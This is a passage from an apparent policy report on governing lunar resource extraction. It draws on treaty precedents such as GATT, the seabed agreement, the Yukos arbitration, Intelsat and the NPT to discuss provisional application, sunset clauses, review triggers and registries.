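Article 25 has little more detail than that. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021) fills many of the gaps. The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its guide is not binding, but most of it describes existing law.

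According to the guide, a provisionally applied treaty creates legally binding obligations unless the states agree otherwise. A state that breaches such an obligation is responsible under international law. Signing a treaty without provisionally applying it creates a much weaker duty.

States can consent to provisional application in several ways:

- The treaty itself can require it from signature, or let each state opt in or out.
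- States can sign a separate agreement. Caribbean governments did this in 2002 for a climate research centre whose founding treaty was waiting for its seventh ratification.
- An international organisation or conference can pass a resolution, provided that it reflects the agreement of the states concerned.
- One state can make a declaration that the others accept. Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, although the convention has no clause allowing this, and no party objected. The commission treats this route as exceptional and thinks the others should accept expressly.

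States can also apply only part of a treaty before it takes effect. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a signatory could choose to apply just the two articles on prohibited and risky arms exports in the meantime. The landmine convention has a similar clause for its central ban, but a state can use it only when it ratifies. The clause therefore helps a government that is waiting for other countries to ratify, but not one that still needs its own parliament's approval.

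Provisional application ends for a state when the treaty enters into force for it, or when it gives notice that it won't join. Article 25 sets no notice period, and the commission decided against adding one, partly to keep provisional application flexible. Leaving does not cancel rights or obligations that arose earlier. If one state commits a serious breach, the others can suspend the treaty towards that state alone and resume once it has remedied the breach.

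### What if the constitution forbids it?

Provisional application lets a government commit its country to a treaty before parliament has voted on it. The commission acknowledges that some constitutions may not allow this, and stresses that it is not a way to bypass domestic procedures.

Once a government has agreed to apply a treaty provisionally, it cannot use its own laws to excuse a breach. It can use them to argue that its consent was invalid only if giving it plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may consent.

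A state can protect itself by having limits on provisional application written into the treaty. A trade agreement between four European countries and southern African states lets each party apply it provisionally "if its constitutional requirements permit", which leaves each government to check its constitution before opting in. Other treaties apply provisionally to every signatory at once, but only as far as its national law allows, so a court may have to decide years later what that law allowed.

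### The trade agreement of 1947

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set the main rules of world trade for almost half a century without ever formally entering into force. In October 1947 eight governments, including the United States, Britain and France, agreed to apply it provisionally from 1 January 1948. They wanted the tariff cuts they had just negotiated to take effect quickly, and expected the charter of a new International Trade Organization to replace much of the agreement soon, but that organization was never created. GATT continued to apply provisionally until the end of 1995, a year after the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the GATT system.

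Part II of the agreement contained most of the rules on taxes, quotas and subsidies. The governments agreed to apply it "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation", so they could start without asking their parliaments to change any laws.

The exemption could have left the rules with little effect if the members had not kept it narrow, as the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement* describes. In 1949 they decided that it covered only mandatory laws, meaning those that left the executive no choice. Brazil could keep a tax that discriminated against imports, because only its Congress could change the rate. In 1990 Thailand could not use the exemption to justify its restrictions on foreign cigarettes, because its law banned imports "except by licence" and officials were free to grant licences.

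The exemption also did not allow a government to reverse a step it had taken towards complying with the rules. In 1976 the United States set an expiry date for an old law protecting its printing industry, then postponed the date in 1982. A GATT panel ruled against the postponement, although the law was no more protective than it had been in 1947.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied provisionally from 1948, and any member could leave on sixty days' notice. Only China, Lebanon, Syria and Liberia did so, all between 1950 and 1953. A member that left risked losing other countries' tariff cuts, and that risk probably kept more governments in than the notice period did. A space agreement would need a similar benefit to keep its members, such as mutual recognition of title to extracted ice.

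The exemption was meant to be temporary, yet in 1989 Norway was still citing a 1934 law to defend its limits on imported apples and pears. Norway lost because the law allowed such limits but did not require them. Countries that joined later could usually exempt laws passed up to the date of their own accession agreements. A space treaty with that rule would encourage governments to pass permissive mining laws before joining. Drafters could avoid both problems by setting one cut-off date for all countries, listing the exempt laws in an annex and ending the exemption after, say, five years.

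### The seabed agreement of 1994

The law of the sea convention was due to enter into force on 16 November 1994 with seabed mining rules that the United States and other industrial countries had rejected. Governments negotiated a second agreement to rewrite those rules, and they needed it to apply from the same day.

The UN General Assembly adopted the agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) reproduces the agreement's unusual provision on provisional application. States that had supported the agreement's adoption would apply it provisionally from 16 November, so far as their own laws allowed, unless they gave notice that they would not or that they wanted to consent separately. Many countries were therefore bound by its rules less than four months after the vote.

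The United States voted for the agreement and signed it soon after. Charney's *U.S. Provisional Application of the 1994 Deep Seabed Agreement* (1994) explains that the government planned to send the convention to the Senate that October, with hearings to follow in the next Congress. The United States therefore began applying the new seabed rules before the Senate had considered them.

The agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996, which ended its provisional application. States that had not ratified it could remain provisional members of the International Seabed Authority until that November. The authority's Council could then extend their membership by up to two years if it was satisfied that they were trying in good faith to join. Eleven states were still provisional members in August 1998, including the United States, Canada, Belgium, Poland and Switzerland, according to the International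 Seabed Authority (1998).

In March 1998 the authority's members elected the United States to the Council for four years, starting in January 1999. But provisional membership ended for everyone on 16 November 1998, and the Senate had still not approved the convention. The United States therefore lost its membership before its new term began and has been an observer since, as the Congressional Research Service (2002) noted.

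The deadline seems to have worked better elsewhere. Belgium and Poland ratified three days before it. Canada took until 2003 and Switzerland until 2009.

The voting clause is the most useful part of this history for space, because it may be the fastest way to bind many states at once. The deadline gave governments a reason to ratify, but its value is more doubtful because it also removed the United States, which the authority badly needed. A space treaty could instead suspend the vote of a state that missed the deadline and keep its duties in place. The state could still leave, but it would have to announce that decision, whereas the United States dropped out because the Senate did nothing.

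### The Energy Charter Treaty and Yukos

The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 protects foreign investors in energy and lets them take governments to arbitration. Russia signed it and applied it provisionally, but never ratified it.

Yukos was then Russia's largest oil company. From 2003 the authorities arrested its leading figures and issued tax demands of more than $24 billion, which it could not pay. They auctioned its main production company for $9.37 billion, and Yukos went bankrupt in 2006. State-owned companies acquired nearly all its remaining assets. Three companies that had held about 61% of the shares claimed compensation under the treaty.

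In July 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ruled that Russia had broken the treaty. The High Court of Justice's *Hulley v Russia* (2026) gives the exact awards:

| Shareholder | Award |
|---|---|
| Hulley Enterprises | $39,971,834,360 |
| Veteran Petroleum | $8,203,032,751 |
| Yukos Universal | $1,846,000,687 |
| Total | $50,020,867,798 |

These figures exclude interest and costs. The tribunal had already reduced the damages by a quarter because Yukos's tax fraud had contributed to the losses.

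Russia's main defence was that it had never validly agreed to arbitrate. Under Article 45 of the treaty, a signatory applied it provisionally only so far as doing so was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". Russia argued that each article should be compared with Russian law, so the arbitration clause would not apply if Russian law did not allow arbitration of such disputes. The tribunal instead asked whether Russian law allowed provisional application at all, found that it did, and concluded that the whole treaty applied.

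In April 2016 the District Court of The Hague agreed with Russia and annulled the awards. An appeal court restored them in February 2020. It held that Article 45 excluded a provision only if national law ruled out applying that kind of provision provisionally, and Russian law had no such rule. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that ruling in November 2021 but sent back a separate allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration. Russia lost on that too, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed its last appeal, calling this "a definitive end" to the dispute over the award (AP, 2025).

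By then the debt had passed $65 billion with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025). In March 2026 the High Court in London confirmed the former shareholders' right to enforce it, according to Kommersant's *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* (2026). Russia appealed, and Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* reports that the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million in security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost. More than twelve years after the awards, the shareholders are still trying to collect.

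Russia announced in August 2009 that it would not join the treaty, and its provisional application ended that October. This did not help Russia in the Yukos case, because the events at Yukos had happened earlier. The treaty also continues to protect, for twenty years after provisional application ends, investments made while it was in effect.

A space treaty with the same clause could produce the same argument over, for example, whether a country's secrecy laws let it withhold the location of a mine. A list of exempt laws would settle most such questions in advance. Finance ministries will also have learned from Yukos that signing a treaty can be very expensive, even before it is ratified. They would probably accept provisional duties more readily if companies could not use them to sue governments for damages, so drafters could leave investor arbitration out until ratification.

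### Which space duties could start at once?

Governments could use the GATT test to sort the duties in a space convention. They could begin at once with the duties their executives can carry out under existing law, and leave the rest until parliaments have acted. The table applies this test to the duties proposed for a first treaty and to a few that might come later.

| Duty | What a government could do at once | What may need a new law |
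|---|---|---|
| Publish planned operations | Publish its own agency's plans, and require plans from companies it licenses | Releasing confidential business information |
| Answer requests to consult within 60 days | All of it | Nothing |
| Keep closed areas below a fixed size | Instruct its agency, and add a condition to licences | Control over work on the surface, if the regulator licenses only launches |
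| Share survey data after three years | Release data from its own missions | Releasing data that companies own |
| Recognise title granted by other members | Promise not to contest it diplomatically | Binding its own courts |
| Charge royalties | Very little | Nearly all of it, since parliaments usually control taxes |

The most important duties for avoiding early conflict are mostly in the middle column. The Outer Space Treaty already requires governments to supervise their companies and consult one another, so a provisional agreement would mainly add dates and distances to these duties.

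Regulators differ in how much they can demand of a company. Luxembourg's 2017 law lets ministers attach limits and supervision terms to each mission they authorise. The US government approved a private lunar lander in 2016 through its launch payload review, because no agency had clear power to license activities on the Moon. A regulator in that position could refuse a launch but might struggle to enforce a size limit after landing.

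However, governments could not easily cite their mining laws to avoid obligations under a provisionally applied treaty. A law that bans missions without a permit resembles Thailand's tobacco law, since it leaves officials free to decide what permits require. The American law of 2015 gives citizens a right to own what they extract, and officials cannot simply cancel that right. But it covers only resources obtained in accordance with the country's international obligations. A provisionally applied limit on closed areas would be such an obligation, so an American company that ignored it might weaken its title to the ice it extracted, although no court has ruled on this.

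### Agreements that take effect on signature

Governments can skip ratification by agreeing that a treaty enters into force when they sign it. The treaty then binds them in full, with no later parliamentary vote that might reject it. Intelsat, the satellite communications organisation, began this way in 1964 with interim agreements.

Some constitutions require parliament to approve important treaties, so applying a treaty before ratification works best when it needs no new laws or money. In the United States, presidents can make some commitments as executive agreements without the Senate's consent, which is how the country accepted the 1947 trade protocol. A later president can often withdraw from such an agreement just as easily.

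The International Space Station's main agreement required ordinary ratification, but the partners started building the station before that was complete. Fifteen governments signed the agreement in January 1998, along with a separate arrangement to follow it as far as their laws allowed until it entered into force. The first module reached orbit that November, and the partners kept building for more than two years before the agreement entered into force in March 2001.

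A few states working near the same lunar crater would probably do best to sign a short agreement on notice and consultation that took effect immediately, and to apply surface limits provisionally while their parliaments considered them. For a treaty open to every country, it would be safer to let each state opt in to provisional application, because constitutions differ so much.

### Preparatory commissions

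States can also set up a treaty's institutions before it enters into force by creating a preparatory commission. This temporary body, usually open to all signatories, hires staff, drafts procedures and builds whatever equipment the treaty will need. It does not by itself put the treaty's main duties into effect.

The most impressive preparatory commission serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Some of them still have not. But the commission has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

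The seabed commission had a harder time. It spent more than a decade preparing for the International Seabed Authority and handled the early investors' sites, but governments then rewrote the mining rules. The UN General Assembly (1994) had to ask the commission to take the changes into account in its final report. Even the commission's draft on the authority's legal immunities went through several more versions between 1996 and 1998.

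A commission is therefore more useful for measurement than for writing detailed regulations that depend on an unfinished political agreement. A space commission could start a public list of planned missions, agree on a standard format for survey data and arrange a joint map of polar ice. This work would remain useful even if the treaty changed or never entered into force.

### Who could stay out or leave?

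Provisional application binds only states that agree to it. If the United States or China did not sign, its companies could ignore the rules. Applying a treaty early also does not make joining it more attractive. It may make ratification less urgent, since governments would already have most of what they wanted, as GATT members did for decades under provisional application.

Signatories can also leave more easily than full parties usually can. Under the default rule, a government whose company had just found a rich ice deposit could announce that it would not ratify, and its duties could end at once. Sample clauses collected by the International Law Commission include better terms. A West African energy protocol requires sixty days' notice. Under a research agreement between the European Community and Jordan, projects already under way continue to completion on the agreed terms even if one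 side decides not to join.

A space treaty could require a year's notice of withdrawal and keep its rules in force for any site where work had already begun. A state that left would then remain subject to the limit on closed ground at its existing mines, but not at new ones. If the industry doubled every year, most of that state's mining could soon be outside the rules.

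## How can early rules avoid becoming obsolete or permanent?

A limit that works for three robotic prospectors on the Moon may be useless for three thousand. Drafters can choose among five kinds of clause to keep an early rule from becoming obsolete or permanent.

| Clause | What it does | Example | If governments cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Ends the rule on a set date | New START, the US–Russian treaty on nuclear warheads, which ended in February 2026 | The rule ends |
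| Compulsory renewal | Ends the rule unless the parties vote to keep it | UN peacekeeping mandates, most of which the Security Council has to renew regularly | The rule ends |
| Scheduled review | Brings the parties together on set dates to consider changes | The five-yearly conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The old rule continues |
| Quantity trigger | Starts a review or a new duty when a measurement passes a threshold | MacAskill's proposed restrictions once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's | A duty written in advance applies anyway, but a review may change nothing |
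| Fast amendment | Changes the rule without each party having to ratify the change | Tacit acceptance in the maritime treaties | The old rule continues |

Early rules are less likely to become permanent if they expire unless renewed, and a fast amendment process can help keep them from becoming obsolete. Some treaties combine these approaches. The Arctic fishing agreement, for example, renews automatically unless a party objects.

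### Tacit acceptance at sea

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea sets standards for ships' construction, lifeboats and radios. Under its 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties expressly accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none had taken effect by 1974. Few governments opposed the amendments, but none made filing an acceptance a priority.

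The 1974 version made silence count as consent. An amendment to most of the technical rules now goes through five steps:

1. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, circulates the proposal at least six months before the debate.
2. The IMO's safety committee votes, together with any parties that are not IMO members. Adoption takes two-thirds of the parties voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present.
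3. Every party then has two years to object, unless the committee chose a different period of at least one year.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that did not object.

At its fastest, the procedure turns a circulated proposal into binding law in about two years. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used it to impose a security code on ships and ports. They adopted the code in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004.

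The parties to a space treaty could amend the maximum size of a closed area in the same way. But a maritime amendment does not bind a state that objects to it, and the state with the largest closed area would be the most likely to object. This matters less at sea because a port can detain any foreign ship that falls below the standard, including one from a state that objected. A lunar mine never has to enter a port, so other states could not enforce the limit this way. The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure would suit such a limit better because it also binds parties that are outvoted.

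The tonnage test would also need changing. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which register ships for foreign owners, together account for more than 40% of the world fleet's carrying capacity, so they can come close to blocking an amendment on their own. If a space treaty weighted objections by the mining capacity each state had licensed, the states with the laxest licences could have the most power to block amendments.

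Governments have accepted fast amendment for some subjects and refused it for others. The 1982 law of the sea convention scheduled a review of the seabed mining rules fifteen years after commercial production began. If the review conference had not agreed within five years, three-quarters of the parties could have adopted and ratified changes that bound everyone. The United States objected to being bound without its consent, and the 1994 agreement removed the procedure. Yet the United States accepts tacit amendment of shipping rules, where it can opt out of changes, and adjustments to ozone rules, which cover only the amounts and dates for listed chemicals. The seabed review could have rewritten the terms on which anyone mined. Space powers would probably accept fast amendment for distances, deadlines and data formats long before they accepted it for royalties.

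### How Intelsat's members replaced their first agreement

Intelsat built the first global network of communications satellites. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in satellite communications, and it wanted a quick success that would impress developing countries. The United States chose to negotiate with a small group (European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia) because that would be faster.

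The interim Intelsat agreement opened for signature and entered into force on 20 August 1964. It gave the United States about 60% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below half. COMSAT, a private American company, managed the system. Important decisions needed votes from other members worth at least 12.5 percentage points on top of the American share. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Americans secured these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them, and expected to do less well the second time.

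Article IX, reproduced in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), set dates for fulfilling the promise. The governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to convene a conference, and the parties would aim to have a new agreement in force by January 1970. Article IX also required the permanent organisation, whatever its form, to protect members' investments, stay open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, and give all its parties a chance to help set policy.

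The talks started on time but finished late. The committee reported in December 1968, and the conference opened in February 1969. A compromise proposed by Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970. Governments agreed on a text in May 1971, and it entered into force in February 1973, three years after the target. The new agreement capped the American vote at 40%, removed COMSAT as manager after a transition, and set up a procedure for approving the separate regional systems that the United States had wanted to prevent.

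The missed target did not harm the service because the interim agreement had no expiry date, and Article XV kept it in force until its replacement was ready. This also meant that the United States lost nothing by delay and kept its majority for three extra years.

The temporary arrangement helped because the other members had little bargaining power in 1964. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Accepting American control for a few years was easier than accepting it permanently, and any member could leave on three months' notice. MacAskill credits the interim arrangement with helping to bring other countries in. But they had other reasons to join, including satellite service, a return on their capital and free access to the technical data, so it is hard to say how much the promise of renegotiation added.

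The United States kept its word because it needed other countries to build ground stations or allow them on their territory, and because bullying its partners would have spoiled the propaganda victory. A state with its own rockets and a working lunar mine might need its partners much less. The list of conditions in Article IX is the part of Intelsat that would carry over best. A space treaty could set now what any later agreement must contain, such as a maximum closed area and some access for every party, while states are still unsure which of them will do well.

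### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states may have nuclear weapons and all other parties promise not to acquire them. In return, every party agrees to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith. Italy and West Germany, among others, were reluctant to give up the option of nuclear weapons forever. Article X therefore gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years from its entry into force in 1970. A conference would then decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to continue it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The decision would bind every party without new ratifications.

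At the 1995 conference in New York, the United States and its allies pressed for indefinite extension. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred renewable terms of 25 years, which would have let them withhold renewal if the nuclear powers had not disarmed. But more than a hundred parties, a clear majority, had signed a proposal for indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote.

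The states without nuclear weapons got a list of disarmament principles, stronger reviews every five years and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. That zone does not exist, and the reviews of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

Making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent was probably good for the world, since its collapse could have led many more countries to build nuclear weapons. It was a bad deal for the states that wanted disarmament, which had only one chance to refuse renewal and did not take it. The outcome differed from Intelsat's partly because Intelsat's members had promised to write new terms, whereas the treaty let a majority make the old terms permanent. Drafters who want a space rule to stay temporary should allow renewals only for fixed periods, because a majority comfortable with the rule will otherwise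 tend to make it permanent.

### Terms measured in years or in computation

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill recommends that any major new law or institution have a reauthorization clause, so that it ends after a period such as 20 years unless the responsible body approves it again. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 19 years.

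A great deal could change in 20 years if AI systems did most of the thinking. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could expire once the world had performed a set amount of computation. If governments set that amount at 20 times the world's current annual computation, the law would last 20 years if the rate stayed constant, but only about four if it doubled every year.

A term measured in computation would suit a rule about AI better than a rule about mining ice. Computing could grow a thousandfold while the Moon still had only one pilot mine, and a mining rule would then expire before anyone had learned much from it. More efficient software would also do more with each operation, so the same quota of computation would span more and more change.

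### What a 20-year review would miss

| Growth in output | Increase over 20 years | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.8-fold | 78 years |
| 10% a year | 6.7-fold | 24 years |
| Doubling every five years | 16-fold | 17 years |
| Doubling every year | About a millionfold | 3.3 years |
| Doubling every six months | About a trillionfold | 1.7 years |

An industry that grows 3% a year will still be recognisable when its rules come up for review after 20 years. If output doubles every year, the industry will be about a million times larger by then. Growth might well slow sooner, but even five years of doubling would multiply output by 32.

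Governments could instead hold a review each time extraction rises tenfold. Reviews would come every 3.3 years if extraction doubled annually, but only every 78 years if it grew 3% a year. A 78-year gap is too long for correcting ordinary mistakes, so a treaty should also set a maximum interval, such as ten years.

The count of tenfold rises needs a sensible starting point, since a rise from 10 kilograms of regolith to 100 would change nothing. If the count began at 100 tonnes a year, governments would hold four reviews by the time annual output reached a million tonnes.

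A review also takes time to produce a rule. Suppose that output doubles every year and that a tenfold rise triggers the fastest version of the maritime procedure, which takes two years. Output will have reached 40 times its original level when the new rule applies, and the next review will be due about 16 months later. Intelsat's members took just over four years to get from the committee's report to the new agreement. At that pace, output would reach about 180 times its original level, and the next review would already be overdue.

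For growth this fast, drafters would have to write some changes into the rules in advance. The law of the sea convention does this for payments on oil and minerals from the continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles. A state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site and 1% of the value or volume of production in the sixth. The rate then rises by a percentage point a year to 7%, without a meeting or vote. A space treaty could similarly halve the largest permitted closed area each time the number of operators near a pole doubled. Such formulas will sometimes be wrong, and a review could correct them, but they would still apply if the review failed.

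### Who would measure a trigger?

Under MacAskill's threshold, new restrictions would begin when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. This raises the question of what counts as the space economy, and the ratio could also fall while mining expands. If space output grew by 50% a year while Earth's doubled every year, space output would be more than 57 times larger after a decade, but its ratio to Earth's would have fallen by about 94%. An industrial explosion that began on Earth could therefore delay the restrictions just as large-scale extraction became possible. If Earth's output stayed flat and space output doubled every year, the threshold would be reached, but space output would pass Earth's less than seven years later.

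A trigger based on physical quantities would avoid this, though each measure has its own weakness.

- **Sales value** depends on bookkeeping when a company uses its own material. If SpaceX made satellites from aluminium it had mined, nobody would have paid a market price for the metal.
- **Tonnage** depends on what counts as output. If a twentieth of the soil in a crater is ice, a miner digs up 20 tonnes for each tonne of water.
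- **Landings** are easy to observe, and states already register spacecraft. But once robots build other robots on the Moon, output can rise without any new landings.
- **Energy use** is hard to hide for long, because nearly all of it ends up as heat that an orbiting infrared camera can detect. The camera cannot tell whether the power ran a mine or a computer.

Operators hold the best data, but those who like the current rule have a reason to under-report. A secretariat could discourage this by counting any operator that failed to report as working at full capacity. States with lunar orbiters could check the figures against their own images. A government that wanted an early renegotiation might inflate the count by digging regolith it didn't need, so the count should cover only refined material. Using two or three measures, and calling a review when any one of them crossed its threshold, would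 be safer still. This might occasionally lead to an unnecessary meeting, but that would do little harm.

Computation may be easier to audit than mining, at least at first. *AI 2040: Plan A* has the United States and China track AI chips through factory and customer records and inspect each other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the plan's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. This is plausible because only a few factories make them. Regolith has no such bottleneck, although in the early years nearly all mining equipment would have to arrive on landers from a handful of companies.

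### Rules that arrive in stages

Hasin's 2021 paper, *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources*, proposes building space law gradually rather than writing a complete set of rules at the start. Hasin criticises scholars for designing comprehensive regimes, usually copied from the law of the sea, that ignore what companies, space powers and other states want. Hasin expects space law to develop through four stages (pioneers, coordination, allocation and regulation), each building on the one before. The 2015 American law started this process by interpreting the Outer Space Treaty without trying to change it. A comprehensive regime would come only when the space powers had reasons to want one and other states had enough leverage to influence them.

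The history of seabed mining supports Hasin on timing, since governments wrote detailed rules in 1982 and had to rewrite them before anyone had mined. The move from coordination to allocation is more doubtful. Pioneers who already hold the best sites have little to gain from sharing them, and other states may lose leverage as the pioneers grow richer. If output doubled every year, the coordination stage might last only a year or two.

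The first agreement could keep early rules from becoming obsolete or permanent by naming the events that start each later stage of regulation, such as the tenth commercial licence or the first thousand tonnes of refined ice. The Hague Building Blocks, a set of draft principles from 2019, similarly call for regulating each activity at the appropriate time. But countries could disagree about when that is, and numerical thresholds would reduce such disputes.

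The space governance supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes the idea of using stages on a much larger scale, distributing 10% of cosmic resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. If each wait were ten times as long as the last, people would receive the tenth instalment in ten billion years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept the supplement's material out of the main scenario because they thought policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

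One critic of the scenario suggests allocating space in stages, starting with everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth. People could decide on each further band of 1,000 light-years later, through some contest or civic process. The second band would hold three to seven times as many stars as the first region, depending on how evenly stars are spread, so the winners of the first round would own a shrinking share of the total as more bands were allocated.

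Readers who discussed the AI Futures Project's plan raised other doubts. One doubted that people would sell their claims cheaply, because if everyone on Earth received a share of the reachable universe, all the money in the world could not buy out more than a small minority. That would ease the fear that ownership would end up with a few rich people. Another asked what would stop believers from telling their AI systems to keep them faithful to a creed forever. A third suggested a general rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. This rule is close to Forethought's test of understanding for early deals and would be just as hard to administer.

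The supplement also suggests that probes sent to other stars carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that would stop colonists from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea and concedes that it would lock in whatever code the nightwatchmen enforced. Making the code too hard to update could block moral progress, but making it too easy would let rogue groups rewrite it. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send updates, and suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another.

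All of this assumes that a claim granted now will still be honoured later. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay from January 2026, attributes the belief that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence to a lack of imagination. If the essay is right, the schedule of the instalments hardly matters.

Releasing lunar ice sites in instalments could work without any of these assumptions. Governments might open a tenth of the surveyed sites, watch the results for five years or until output rose tenfold, and then decide how to release the next tenth. Mistakes in the first round would affect only those sites. The hard part would be keeping miners off the other nine-tenths in the meantime, which amounts to a moratorium on them.

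### Does expiry favour the strong?

A rule that expires or needs renewal gives states another chance to bargain, and the side that has grown stronger will do better than it did the first time. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they start equal, America's is about nine times the size of China's after ten years. Suppose the two had agreed to split lunar sites evenly for ten years, and that each side's chance of winning a race for them matched its share of the combined economy. On the square-root valuation used earlier, America would have accepted 25% of the sites at the start but would demand at least 81% at renewal. After a five-year term, its economy would be about three times the size of China's, and America would demand at least 56%.

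A temporary split is worth less to the side that expects to fall behind, because the guarantee ends when that side needs it most, while the side that expects to pull ahead loses little by signing. Setting a fixed date for new talks could also start a race to land equipment just before them.

Compulsory renewal helps governments that would rather have no rule. In 2014 the UN Security Council authorised aid deliveries into Syria without the Syrian government's consent, and it had to renew the authorisation regularly. Russia, which opposed the arrangement, used the renewals to cut the approved border crossings from four to one during 2020. In July 2023 it vetoed a further renewal, and the authorisation lapsed. An agreement can also expire before the parties have replaced it. New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation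 in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

Permanent agreements can fail too, so avoiding expiry dates would not solve the problem. Choosing carefully what happens when a rule lapses would help more. If a lapse means that anyone may mine anywhere, the strongest miner gains by blocking renewal. If it means that no party may open a new site, the fastest-growing miner has the most to lose from a deadlock. Governments could also guarantee each party a modest minimum share indefinitely and let only the rules on everything above it expire.

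Investors worry instead that rules will expire, a concern Madison raised with Jefferson in 1790. He warned that if laws lapsed every 19 years, most property rights would lapse with them unless legislators acted in time. People would fight over whether to revive the old rights or redesign them, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021) applies similar reasoning to space, arguing that a fundamental role of government is to set rules that let investors know what to expect. The council estimated that private space investment could double in eight years because of President Trump's executive actions and other improvements in property rights. The council worked for Trump, so its forecast deserves some caution, but few lenders would finance a 15-year mine under a rule that might expire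 in five years.

Intelsat dealt with this by promising in 1964 that any later agreement would protect members' investments. A space treaty could do the same by letting each licence run for its full term, at a fixed tonnage, even if the general rules changed. If the industry grew fast, these licences would soon cover only a small share of output. For example, if total output doubled every year and the existing mines stayed at their licensed limits, those mines would produce about 3% of the total after five years.

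The same promise would cause problems if made to a power station on a sunlit crater rim, because the number of suitable rims doesn't grow with the industry. An operator with a 20-year licence there would still be blocking everyone else after four five-yearly renewals. Licences for those sites should be shorter, or should require the operator to sell power to newcomers at a regulated price.

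## Could a registry order claims without granting territory?

Any limit on mining sites, such as a short licence for a sunlit crater rim, depends on a reliable record of who is working where. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, states already tell the United Nations what they launch. The convention was designed for satellites, so it covers very little of what other operators near a lunar mine would need to know.

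### What states register now

A state that launches an object into Earth orbit or beyond must send the UN Secretary-General five details: the launching state or states, a registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic shape of the orbit, and the object's "general function". It must do this "as soon as practicable", but there is no fixed deadline. Governments can describe the function as vaguely as they like. Russia, for example, typically says only that its military satellites serve its Ministry of Defence.

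The convention doesn't require states to report where on the Moon a lander will touch down, what it will do there or how long it will stay. Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen (2023) point out in *One Small Step* that it is also unclear whether an operator may register a spacecraft for landing and then use it for mining. They want states to add the location, dates and type of each surface operation to their registrations, and operators to declare an "intent to" mine for sale, do research or carry out maintenance. The UN's committee on outer space could put this in its non-binding guidelines much faster than states could amend a treaty.

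But Cutie and colleagues also want a registry entry to "establish usage rights" over part of a celestial body, which goes much further than publishing a location.

### Three kinds of registry

| Registry | What an entry does | Existing example | Fit with the non-appropriation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells others about an operation | Registration Convention | No conflict, because an entry gives no right to the site |
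| Coordination | Obliges operators to settle conflicts with their neighbours | Satellite frequencies | Little conflict, because Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty already requires consultation |
| Priority | Lets one operator work a site first, for a limited time | Seabed exploration areas of the 1980s | Disputed, because others lose the use of the site for a while |

The differences between types of registry can become unclear in practice. A company might cite an old entry in a notice registry as evidence that it got there first. A coordination registry can also come to favour early arrivals, as happened with satellites.

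### Frequencies and orbits

Satellites that use the same frequency can drown out each other's signals. Governments prevent this through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, in four steps:

1. A government files a planned system on its operator's behalf, and the ITU publishes the frequencies and orbits.
2. The government negotiates with others whose systems might suffer interference. Those that filed earlier generally have the stronger position.
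3. It notifies the ITU of the final details, and the ITU checks them against the rules.
4. The ITU records the frequencies in its master register, and later systems have to avoid interfering with them.

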